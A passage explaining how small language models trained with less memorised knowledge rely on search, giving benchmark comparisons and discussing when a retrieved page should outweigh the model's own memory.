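The model with less knowledge searched more often than the ordinary model and made fewer unsupported statements. In another test, its advantage was greatest when the search had missed the passage with the answer. It scored 62.7 in those cases, and the ordinary model scored 54.3. When the passage was present, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. The model with less knowledge also declined to answer more often when the evidence was insufficient.

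These models were tiny and had trained on little text, so the ordinary model had few reliable memories to lose. A model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 76% of the FACTS memory questions correctly, would lose far more if its memory were removed. It would also lose a defence against pages with wrong information. The same 2026 paper on small agents describes a case where the system used a wrong value for an identifier from a search, even though the model had learned the right one.

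Whether to trust a page or the model's memory depends on the claim. If a recent page from the football club names a new coach, it should outweigh anything the model learned before its cut-off. If a single page gives an unfamiliar year of birth for a famous composer, the page is more likely to be wrong than the model. The model has no reliable memory of the organist, so its answer can only be as reliable as the page.
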